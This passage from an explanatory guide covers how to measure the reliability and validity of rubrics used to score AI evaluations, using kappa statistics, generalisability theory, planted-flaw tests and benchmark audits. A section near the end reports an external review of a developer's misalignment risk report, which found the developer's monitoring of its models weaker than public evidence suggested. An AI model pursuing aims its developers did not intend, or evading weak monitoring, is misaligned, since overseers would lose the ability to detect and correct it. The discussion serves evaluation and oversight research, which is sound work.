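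The sample should cover every type of evaluation the rubric is for and include both weak and strong ones, because reliability can look poor when the cases are alike (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2024, *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*). A team can add weak evaluations on purpose to check that reviewers recognise them. But if most real evaluations are similar, the resulting kappa will overstate reliability in everyday use, so the team should also report agreement on a random sample.

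Documents from one developer often share a template, so a team learns less from ten system cards from the same company than from ten from different companies. Angulo and colleagues allowed for this by resampling organisations instead of individual documents when they calculated their intervals.

The reviewers should resemble the people who will use the rubric, and none of them should have helped to write it. Ideally they come from at least two teams that have not discussed the rubric with each other. They can practise on pilot evaluations and discuss them, but those evaluations must stay out of the main sample, because agreement on them partly reflects the discussion.

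Before scoring starts, the team should register which statistic it will use, any weights, the threshold for each criterion, how it will count "not applicable", and how many rounds of revision it will allow. Otherwise it could try several coefficients and publish the highest.

### Choosing the statistic

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examined how 55 papers, mostly about evaluating AI agents, reported agreement between raters. Eleven used a suitable statistic and explained the choice, and two used a suitable one without saying how to interpret it. Another 11 used a statistic that did not fit their design, five gave only percent agreement, and 26 gave no agreement statistic. Percent agreement is not corrected for chance, so 31 papers lack a chance-corrected statistic, rather than the 26 Caban reports.

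Five of the 55 papers collected no ratings, so they had nothing to report. Caban also chose papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so these counts are not estimates of how common the failures are in the field.

Some of the mismatches are easy to avoid. Five papers used an unweighted kappa for graded scores. Four calculated agreement between repeated runs of one model, which shows only how consistent that model is with itself.

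The table draws on Caban's rules, Vanbelle and colleagues, and James's *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics for language data.

| Design | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| The same two reviewers answer a yes-or-no question about every evaluation | Cohen's kappa |
| The same two reviewers give graded scores | Weighted kappa, with the weights stated |
| Three or more reviewers answer a yes-or-no question, with the same number of answers for each evaluation | Fleiss' kappa |
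| Three or more reviewers give graded scores, or some scores are missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Reviewers give numerical totals | Intraclass correlation for a single reviewer |
| Nearly all the answers are the same | One of the above, with AC1 or AC2 and the full table of answers |

These rules leave room for dispute. Caban and three language models independently coded all 55 papers. They agreed well on which statistic each paper used (Krippendorff's alpha 0.83) but much less on whether it was suitable (0.54). For example, Caban treats any use of Cohen's kappa with more than two raters as an error, while Vanbelle and colleagues recommend a version of it for several observers. A team should therefore report which statistic it used and why.

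### How many evaluations to score

*CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI*, a study of dental scans, planned its sample with a standard approximation for the 95% interval around kappa. With n cases, the interval extends this far in each direction:

1.96 × √(pₒ(1 − pₒ) / n) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose two reviewers answer a yes-or-no question about 30 evaluations, each says "yes" half the time, and they agree on 80%. Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is 0.60. The standard error of the observed agreement is √(0.16 / 30), or 0.073. Dividing this by 0.5 (one minus chance agreement) and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.29, so the 95% confidence interval for kappa is 0.31 to 0.89.

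The interval is wider if one answer is rare. The table shows how far it extends on each side of a kappa of 0.60.

| Evaluations scored by both reviewers | "Yes" and "no" equally common | One answer given 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 250 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

With 30 evaluations and a rare answer, the upper end of the interval would be above 1, which is impossible. The approximation is not valid here, and the study provides almost no information about that criterion.

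The number of cases needed rises quickly as the estimate gets more precise. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* calculates that estimating a kappa of 0.70 to within 0.05 takes 784 observations. Scales with several levels need fewer cases if reviewers use all the levels. *Interrater and intrarater agreement and reliability of ratings*, a study of the shape of an opening in the skull, needed at least 35 images to estimate a kappa of 0.4 to within 0.2, assuming five equally common categories. A yes-or-no question would need about 81 images.

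A criterion can also pass a threshold by luck when the study is small. If its true kappa is 0.60 and the answers split evenly, two reviewers scoring 30 evaluations will get a kappa of at least 0.70 about a quarter of the time. Applying the threshold to the lower end of the confidence interval is safer. With 30 evaluations, the observed kappa would have to be about 0.81 for the lower end to reach 0.60. Pallikala and Hariprasad plan to use six benchmarks. With that number, a kappa of 0.70 on one sub-criterion would be uncertain by roughly 0.5 in each direction, even if the three possible scores were equally common.

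The formula accounts for chance variation in which evaluations the team drew, but not in which reviewers it recruited. Kaiser's pairs of reviewers differed widely in how well they agreed on the same studies, so having one pair score more evaluations could give a very precise estimate of how well an unusual pair agrees.

### Scoring, analysing and retesting

Reviewers should score alone, each in a different random order. Angulo and colleagues varied the order because reviewers' standards can drift as they work. If everyone used the same order, their standards might drift on the same documents, making agreement look higher than it is. The team should calculate agreement and save the results before anyone starts settling disagreements.

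If reviewers quote evidence, a program can check whether the quotations appear in the paper. Caban did this for the three language models and could not find 8% to 10% of their quotations in the papers the models were coding. Nobody could trace those codes to the evidence offered, though the codes may still have been correct.

The team should then analyse each criterion separately, because pooling can raise kappa without any improvement in agreement, as it did for Angulo's coders. Suppose two reviewers answer at random without reading the evaluations, and each says "yes" 90% of the time on one criterion and 10% of the time on another. They agree on 82% of evaluations for each criterion, and kappa is 0 for both. When the team pools the criteria, agreement is still 82%, but half of all answers are "yes". Chance agreement drops from 0.82 to 0.50, and kappa becomes (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50),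 or 0.64.

When a criterion fails the test, the team can use the reviewers' reasons to find the cause, rewrite the criterion and test it again. The retest needs new evaluations, since reviewers may remember the old ones and how the team settled them. The team should also limit the number of attempts and publish the results of every round. A criterion with a true kappa of 0.60 has about a one-in-four chance of reaching 0.70 in each test of 30 evaluations, so it will probably pass at least one of three tests even if the rewrites don't improve it.

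Some criteria may never pass. Caban cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated AI responses about mental health, with intraclass correlations of only 0.09 to 0.30. In such cases, Caban advises accepting that nobody has yet defined the quality well enough to measure it, rather than lowering the threshold.

### How many reviewers to average

If single reviewers are unreliable, a team can average several of them. Rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula from the radiomics example gives the number of reviewers, k, whose average reaches a reliability of R when one reviewer's reliability is ρ:

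k = R(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R))

Suppose the team wants a reliability of 0.80 and a single reviewer's scores have a reliability of 0.35. Then k, the number of reviewers needed, is (0.80 × 0.65) / (0.35 × 0.20), or 7.4. The team needs eight reviewers, because seven would reach only 0.79. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.60, k is 2.7 and three reviewers are enough. Improving the rubric enough to raise reliability from 0.35 to 0.60 can therefore eliminate five readings of every evaluation. To reach a reliability of 0.90, the team would need 17 reviewers at 0.35 or six at 0.60.

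Textbooks usually derive the formula by assuming that the parts being averaged are interchangeable. For reviewers, this would mean that they are equally accurate and measure the same thing. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, show that this assumption is stricter than necessary for test questions. The formula is a good approximation for long tests if the questions are drawn at random from a large pool and their errors are uncorrelated. In their simulations, it could overestimate reliability when applied to a short test of several different abilities. It might do the same for a small panel whose members each care about a different aspect of quality.

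More reviewers of the same kind must also be available, at least in principle. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of parents rating their child, where nobody can recruit a third or fourth. The same problem arises if only two people know enough to judge a specialised safety test.

The assumption that errors are uncorrelated is the hardest one for reviewers of AI evaluations to meet, because teammates often make the same mistakes, and averaging their scores cannot remove those. The formula also applies only to averages, so it does not give the reliability of a majority vote or of a rating based on the worst criterion.

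### Separating the sources of disagreement

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, can deal with shared errors by estimating them separately. It splits the variance of the scores by source. *Reliability of Health Information on the Internet* explains that the Spearman-Brown formula can vary only one thing, such as the number of raters, whereas generalisability theory can vary several at once.

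Suppose several teams have scored the same evaluations with a rubric worth up to 16 points, and the analysis gives these invented results:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Evaluations differ in quality, averaged over all teams | 4.0 |
| Some teams are stricter than others | 0.5 |
| Teams disagree about particular evaluations | 1.5 |
| Some reviewers are stricter than their teammates | 0.5 |
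| Teammates disagree about particular evaluations | 2.0 |
| A reviewer gives a different score on another occasion, and all other variation | 1.5 |

The total is 10.0, of which only 4.0 comes from the evaluations. If one reviewer from any team scores each evaluation once, reliability is 4.0 / 10.0, or 0.40.

A narrower study would give the same rubric a much higher reliability. If one reviewer scored everything twice, only the last source would count as error, and reliability would be 7.5 / 9.0, or 0.83. If all the reviewers came from one team, that team's habits would count as part of the quality being measured, and reliability would be 5.5 / 9.5, or 0.58. All three figures are correct, but only 0.40 applies to someone who wants to know whether a different team would give the same score.

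These variances can also be used to compare designs before paying for them. If t teams each supply r reviewers, and each reviewer scores every evaluation on o occasions, the error variance of the average is:

(0.5 + 1.5) / t + (0.5 + 2.0) / (t × r) + 1.5 / (t × r × o)

Reliability is 4.0 divided by the sum of 4.0 and this error. For rankings, strictness doesn't matter as long as the same reviewers score every evaluation, so both 0.5 terms drop out. Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, where the intraclass correlation for "agreement" counts differences in strictness as error and the one for "consistency" ignores them.

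| Who scores each evaluation | Reliability of the score itself | Reliability for ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, once | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| One reviewer, four times | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Four reviewers from one team | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Two reviewers from each of two teams | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| One reviewer from each of four teams | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The last four designs all take four readings per evaluation, but spreading them over four teams helps most. When scores need to hold up with other teams, four reviewers from one team have a reliability of 0.57, and adding more reviewers from that team could never raise it above 0.67. A team that knew only its own reliability of 0.58 would use the Spearman-Brown formula and wrongly expect 0.85 for four reviewers.

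The same analysis works for language models, with models and prompts in place of teams. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies it to simulated scores for language learners' written requests. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed almost perfectly, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. But when the analysis treated other models and prompts as equally acceptable, the reliability of a single score was 0.74 for ranking and 0.67 for the score itself. Running the same model and prompt five times raised the reliability for ranking only to 0.78, while using four scores from two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88.

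To estimate each source separately, the study must vary each one. For example, two teams of three reviewers could all score the same 60 evaluations, and each reviewer could rescore 15 of them a month later. The 450 scorings would take about 128 hours even at the 17 minutes per result that Crocker's reviewers took with clinical trials. Two teams would still give only a rough estimate of how much teams differ in general. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance between three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

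### How reliable is reliable enough

Even a reliability of 0.40 may be enough for private feedback, because the developer can check the reviewer's reasons against the evaluation and easily ignore a mistaken criticism. The developer should not rely much on the score itself.

A public ranking needs more reliable scores, especially if it separates evaluations of similar quality. Suppose two evaluations would differ by one point if very many teams scored them. With the invented variances, one reviewer who scored both would put them in the wrong order 38% of the time, and a panel of one reviewer from each of four teams would do so 26% of the time. If the difference were three points, these error rates would fall to 17% and 3%. The true rates are higher if different reviewers score different evaluations, as often happens in large reviews, because the reviewers' strictness then affects the order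 too. Publishing broad groups would be more honest than publishing exact places.

Release decisions need the highest reliability. Caban proposes a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a model can be deployed. The guidelines cited for the PEDro scale recommend 0.90 for judging a single trial. But no single threshold can ensure a correct pass or fail decision when an evaluation's score is very close to the pass mark.

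The standard error is more useful for deciding whether something passes. It is the typical distance between a score and its long-run average, calculated as the square root of the error variance. *Multisource feedback to assess pediatric practice* describes one instrument for assessing doctors that needs at least eight raters to bring this error down to 0.40. In the invented example, the standard error is 2.4 points for one reviewer and 1.2 points for the panel from four teams.

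Suppose the pass mark is 10 out of 16 and scoring errors follow a bell curve. If an evaluation has probability p of passing each time it is scored, two independent scorings will disagree about whether it passes with probability 2p(1 − p). The table gives this probability for evaluations at different distances from the pass mark.

| Distance of long-run average from the pass mark | One reviewer (reliability 0.40) | Panel from four teams (0.73) | Reliability of 0.90 |
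|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 point | 45% | 33% | 12% |
| 2 points | 33% | 10% | Under 1% |
| 3 points | 20% | 1% | Under 1% |

If the average evaluation also scores 10, rescoring would change the result for 37% of all evaluations with one reviewer, 24% with the panel and 14% with a reliability of 0.90. In this example, reaching 0.90 would take 14 reviewers, each from a different team.

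Extra readings matter most for evaluations near the pass mark, so sending only those within two points of it to a second panel saves work. A regulator that is more worried about passing a weak evaluation than failing a sound one can also raise the mark. If it required 12 points instead of 10, an evaluation with a long-run average of 10 would pass only 5% of the time, but one with an average of 12 would fail half the time.

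### What a published score should state

Medical researchers already have a reporting standard for such studies, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies. Vanbelle and colleagues add that authors should report how common each score was and give a plain measure, such as percent agreement, next to any coefficient. Kishore's checklist for language models also includes the prompts, model versions and number of runs. For an AI evaluation, a published score should state:

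- the result scored, the documents used, and the version of the rubric
- the decision the score is meant to support
- who the reviewers were, how they trained, and any ties to the developer or the rubric's authors
- the independent scores, the final score, and how the reviewers settled differences
- for each criterion, the number of evaluations scored more than once, the table of answers, percent agreement, and a coefficient with its interval
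- whether the agreement figures compare members of one team or separate teams
- the standard error of the total and, if there is a pass mark, the chance that rescoring would change the result
- any departure from the registered plan, including earlier rounds of testing

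## Checking whether agreed scores are correct

A reliability study can't detect when reviewers agree on a wrong score. Some trial reports state only that a statistics department or pharmacy carried out the randomisation. Cochrane's handbook doesn't count this as a description of the method, so reviewers using the original risk-of-bias tool should rate the random sequence "unclear". *Risk of bias judgments for random sequence generation in Cochrane systematic reviews* covers 124 such trials, and Cochrane reviewers rated 123 of them "low" risk. Two reviewers who independently rated such trials "low" at that rate would agree about 98% of the time, even though nearly all their ratings would break the handbook's rule.

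Across all 10,103 trials in that study, 12% of the ratings conflicted with the handbook. Ratings of blinding followed the handbook less often. According to *Assessing the risk of performance and detection bias in Cochrane reviews*, 74% of ratings for the blinding of patients and carers followed it, and 78% of ratings for the blinding of outcome assessors did. Among "low" ratings, the shares were 47% and 62%.

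A rating can follow the handbook and still be wrong. A pharmacy that handles randomisation probably uses a computer, so "low" may be the correct rating for most of the 123 trials. Checking whether ratings are correct requires evidence from outside the handbook, such as an error that the researchers planted.

### How low reliability weakens the comparison

Unreliable scores cannot correlate strongly with anything else, because part of each score is noise. Charles Spearman published the formula for this effect, called attenuation, in 1904:

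observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the other measure)

Suppose a team wants to know whether benchmarks with higher rubric scores have fewer faulty tasks. The true correlation between quality and freedom from faults is 0.70, one reviewer's scores have a reliability of 0.40, and the audit that counts the faults has a reliability of 0.80. The team can expect to observe a correlation of about 0.40 (0.70 × √(0.40 × 0.80)). Even if the true correlation were perfect, the team could expect to observe only 0.57. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.70 correlation at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 48 benchmarks, compared with 14 if both measures were perfectly reliable.

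The formula assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same people score the benchmarks and audit them, their opinions can affect both measures and make the correlation too high.

Hartling and colleagues (2012) looked for a link between risk-of-bias ratings and the size of treatment effects in 154 trials, and found none. They suggest that there may be no link, that biases in opposite directions may have cancelled out, or, most likely, that the sample was too small. Only one of the trials had a low overall risk of bias, so there was almost nothing to compare the others with. Low agreement between the reviewers would also have weakened any observed link.

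### Twenty-five scales for the same trials

*The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis* (Jüni, Witschi and colleagues, 1999) applied 25 quality scales to the same 17 trials. The trials compared a newer form of the drug heparin with the standard form for preventing blood clots after surgery. For each scale, the researchers divided the trials into high and low quality and pooled the results of each group.

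With six of the scales, the high-quality trials showed little or no advantage for the newer drug, while the low-quality trials favoured it. With seven others, the pattern was reversed. With the remaining 12, both groups of trials gave similar results. Depending on the scale, the risk of a clot with the newer drug in the high-quality trials was anywhere from 63% to 90% of the risk with the standard one. Two teams using different scales could therefore have scored every trial with perfect reliability and still reached opposite conclusions about the drug.

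The total scores had no significant association with the trials' results, so Jüni and colleagues recommended examining individual features instead. They tested three, and only one had a significant association. Trials in which the people assessing outcomes knew who had received which drug exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by an average of 35%. The support for this feature is weak, because the confidence interval runs from 1% to 57% and three tests at the 5% level have a 14% chance of at least one false positive if they are independent. The evidence against relying on total scores is stronger, because the scales gave contradictory results.

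### Whether trials with worse ratings exaggerate

Larger studies compare trials within many meta-analyses. They divide the odds ratio in trials with a suspected flaw by the odds ratio in trials without it, which gives a ratio of odds ratios. When an odds ratio below 1 means that the treatment helped, a ratio of odds ratios below 1 means that the flawed trials exaggerated the benefit. For example, if the odds ratio is 0.80 in trials without the flaw and the ratio of odds ratios is 0.87, then the odds ratio in the flawed trials is about 0.70.

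*Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates* (2012) combined data from seven earlier studies. Savović, Turner and colleagues used ratings that Cochrane reviewers had already published (*Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews*, 2017). In the MetaBLIND study, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues worked out for themselves who had been blinded in each trial (*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, 2020). Wang, Parpia and colleagues pooled 41 studies of this kind (*Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, 2024). The table gives the ratios with their 95% intervals.

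| Study | Data | Random sequence | Concealment | Blinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates* | 1,973 trials | 0.89 (0.82 to 0.96) | 0.93 (0.87 to 0.99) | 0.87 (0.79 to 0.96) |
| Savović and colleagues | 2,443 trials | 0.91 (0.86 to 0.98) | 0.92 (0.86 to 0.98) | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.93) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | 1,153 trials | Not tested | 0.88 to 0.95 in three groups of trials | Patients reporting their own outcomes: 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34). Assessors of subjective outcomes: 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
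| Wang, Parpia and colleagues | 41 studies | 0.94 (0.90 to 0.97) | 0.92 (0.88 to 0.97) | Patients reporting their own outcomes: 0.36 (0.28 to 0.48). Assessors of subjective outcomes: 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |

The studies broadly agree that poor or unclear randomisation is associated with a modest exaggeration of effects, about 5% to 12%. But much of this association may reflect how well the trials were reported. In the study by Savović and colleagues, reviewers rated the random sequence "unclear" in 50% of trials and "high risk" in only 3%. The analysis combined the two ratings, so it mainly compared trials whose reports described the method with trials whose reports didn't. After adjustment for the other ratings, the ratio moved to 0.95 and its interval included 1. Missing data had no clear effect even before adjustment (ratio 0.98).

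The evidence on blinding conflicts. Moustgaard and colleagues found no average effect, even for the most subjective outcomes, while Wang, Parpia and colleagues found very large effects. For outcomes that patients report themselves, the two intervals do not overlap. Seven of the 41 studies pooled by Wang, Parpia and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded groups within the same trial, which rules out many differences between trials as explanations. MetaBLIND, the study by Moustgaard and colleagues, could only compare separate trials, but it took more care to establish who was blinded, for example by writing to the trials' investigators. Its researchers don't recommend abandoning blinding, and they list imprecision and mistaken classification among the possible reasons for their result.

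Misclassifying trials can make an exaggeration look smaller than it is. For example, if half of all trials were unblinded, these trials had a true ratio of 0.80, and reviewers misclassified 20% of each kind, the observed ratio would be about 0.87. A 20% exaggeration would then look like 13%. Savović and colleagues think inconsistent reviewers may have diluted their estimates in this way.

Cochrane's ratings were an imperfect guide to whether trials were blinded. Moustgaard and colleagues used them to pick out 289 meta-analyses that seemed to contain both blinded and unblinded trials, but when they read the trials, they found that only 189 of the meta-analyses did. Some of the ratings may still have been defensible, because a reviewer can reasonably rate an unblinded trial "low risk" if its outcome is hard to influence.

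Even a clear association doesn't prove that a criterion measures what its name suggests. In the study by Savović and colleagues, poor ratings for blinding had a ratio of 0.83 for both deaths and subjective outcomes. Knowing which treatment a patient received can hardly affect whether a doctor records a death, although it might affect the patient's care. The trials with poor ratings may therefore have been weak in other ways. In the 2012 study, however, the exaggeration came mainly from subjective outcomes, as one would expect if poor blinding caused it.

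Researchers could run a similar test on AI evaluations by checking whether model scores drop more on fresh questions for benchmarks that reviewers rated poorly for contamination. Scores did drop on fresh questions for GSM8K, but one benchmark can't show whether the ratings predict the drop.

### Papers with planted errors

Researchers avoid much of this uncertainty when they plant the errors themselves. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, altered a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two weaknesses on average. *The Peer Review Process* reports that the paper contained eight planted errors and that nobody found more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed how many errors the reviewers found.

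In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed the *British Medical Journal*'s training trial, in which 607 reviewers received papers with nine major errors each. Before any training, they found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper. They did little better on the next two, with averages of 2.71 and 3.0. They noticed biased randomisation most often, but fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection mentioned it.

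Reviewers like these can agree fairly often and still not be very useful. If two reviewers each find a quarter of the errors independently, they give the same answer on 62.5% of them, but nine out of ten of those agreements are errors that both missed. Adding a third reviewer would raise the share of errors that at least one person finds from 44% to 58%, and eight reviewers would find about 90%. These shares would be lower if some errors are hard for everyone to find.

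*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert errors that undermined the main claims of research papers, producing 713 test cases. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, located 39% of the errors when it could name ten suspect passages per paper. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this figure is a poor guide to what models can do now, but a team could test any model it wants to use as a reviewer the same way.

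### Planting flaws in an AI evaluation

To test a rubric for AI evaluations, a team could take several evaluations that experts have checked thoroughly and make two altered copies of each, one with a serious flaw and one with a harmless change, such as a different but equally good way of sampling questions. Each reviewer would score only one version of an evaluation, chosen at random, without knowing whether it contained a flaw. The harmless changes are necessary because a reviewer who complains about everything would find every planted flaw.

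The flaws should include some that reviewers can find only by opening the evaluation's files.

| Planted flaw | Where a reviewer could find it | Criterion that should get a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| The report claims that the model can assist in a laboratory, but the test used only written questions | Report | Whether the test supports the claim |
| One model gets ten attempts per question and its rivals get one | Appendix | Fair comparison |
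| The answer key is wrong for 15% of the questions | Test questions | Accuracy of the answer key |
| The scoring program accepts a blank answer | Program code | Accuracy of the scoring |

The team should check whether the total falls and whether the right criterion loses points. If reviewers mark down the documentation because they noticed a bad answer key, the total may look sensible while the individual scores mislead the developer. If no reviewer working from the report alone notices the blank-answer flaw, more training will not help, because the evidence isn't in the report.

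Suppose reviewers flag 24 of 30 flawed evaluations and 6 of 30 sound ones. Their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 90%, and their false alarm rate is 20%. If half of all real evaluations had such a flaw, 80% of the reviewers' warnings would be correct, but if only one in ten had it, 31% would be. A regulator therefore cannot judge how seriously to take a warning from the detection rate alone.

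Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than natural ones, or odd in ways that reveal they were planted. The test would be more realistic if it used versions of benchmarks from before their maintainers corrected faults, but it would work only if the reviewers hadn't heard about the corrections.

### Defects that reviewers miss on paper

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for benchmarks in which an AI agent carries out a task, such as repairing software. The checklist covers whether an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested, whether the scoring identifies success correctly, and whether the developers report the benchmark's limitations. Checking the first two often means examining the tasks and the scoring code.

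One of the benchmarks they examined, τ-bench, tests customer-service agents and scores them partly on the final state of a database. Customers sometimes ask for things that the company's policy forbids, and the database should then stay unchanged. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Two reviewers could have read the description of the scoring and agreed that it was clear and objective without suspecting this problem. Running a do-nothing agent would have exposed it.

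Zhu and colleagues estimate that such faults can make an agent's performance look up to 100% better or worse than it is, in relative terms. When they applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a complex cybersecurity benchmark, the overestimate of agents' performance fell by 33%.

Inspecting the tasks does not guarantee a correct verdict either. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, to remove faulty tasks from an earlier benchmark. Three software developers checked each task separately, and OpenAI dropped any task that even one of them considered seriously flawed (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). A later audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, which one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, including tests that reject correct solutions (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

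That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark, and each had passed three independent checks. The share among all 500 tasks is unknown because the auditors chose difficult tasks, which are more likely to be faulty. The original reviewers could agree and be wrong partly because an overly narrow test can look sensible until someone submits a correct solution written differently.

Audits can be disputed too. The research organisation FutureHouse examined chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025) reports that published research contradicted the official answers to 29% of these questions. The benchmark's developers later reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and estimated the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%.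 Anyone who uses an audit to check a rubric should therefore also measure the audit's reliability, as the attenuation formula requires.

A direct test would have reviewers score many benchmarks from their documents, have other people audit the tasks, and compare the results. *BetterBench*, with 24 benchmarks, is too small for this because it would give only about an even chance of detecting the observed correlation of 0.40 from the earlier example. The automated audit by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues covers 168, which would be enough if people confirmed a sample of its findings and independent reviewers scored the same benchmarks.

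### Evidence outside the public report

Some evidence about an AI evaluation never becomes public. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But it called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

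METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Two careful reviewers who saw only the public version could have agreed on a higher score for monitoring, and a third reviewer with the same document would probably not have corrected them.

This is a single case, and outsiders can't inspect the withheld examples to check whether METR interpreted them correctly. But a regulator could find out how often this happens by having a few reviewers score the evaluation before and after reading the private material, and publishing how much each score changed. If the scores regularly fell, the regulator would know that ratings based on public reports were too generous.

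### Writing for the rubric

Once a rubric is public, developers can write their reports to satisfy it. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that developers could "game" *BetterBench* by concentrating on the easy criteria, since all criteria have equal weight. For example, a benchmark that averages 8 on the 14 design criteria falls short of the pass mark of 10. Its developers could describe some intended users, explain how it differs from similar benchmarks and report the score that random guessing would earn. If this raised the scores on those three criteria from 5 to 15 each, the average would reach 10.1 with no change to the test questions.

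Reuel and colleagues reply that a benchmark that meets only the easy criteria is still better than one that meets none. This is true of many items on their list. A contact address lets users report faults, and the random-guessing score helps them interpret a model's result. Adding these improves a benchmark, whatever the developers' motives.

The reply is less convincing when people use the scores to choose between benchmarks. A benchmark whose developer spends a week on documentation may end up with a higher score than one whose developer spends the week correcting the answer key, and users would then trust the wrong benchmark. The risk is greater because *BetterBench* does not assess whether a benchmark measures the ability it claims to.

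Easy criteria may also become less useful as evidence of a benchmark's quality in other respects. Among the 24 benchmarks, scores for design correlated at 0.69 with scores for usability, which covers implementation, documentation and maintenance. Developers who keep good documentation may tend to be careful in general, but the same reviewers gave both sets of scores, so their overall impressions may have influenced both. If developers start improving their documentation only to raise their scores, good documentation will be weaker evidence that the rest of their work is good.

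Reviewers can make gaming harder by asking for evidence instead of statements. For example, they can ask for the scoring program's output for blank, wrong and correct answers, which is useful in itself and harder to fake than a statement that the developers validated the program. Random audits would also make gaming harder. If a regulator fully audited a random 10% of evaluations without warning, a developer that submitted 20 a year would have an 88% chance of at least one audit that year.

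Those audits would also show whether the rubric still works. If scores rise over several years and auditors find fewer faults, the evaluations are probably improving. If auditors find as many faults as before despite the higher scores, developers have probably learned how to write for the rubric.
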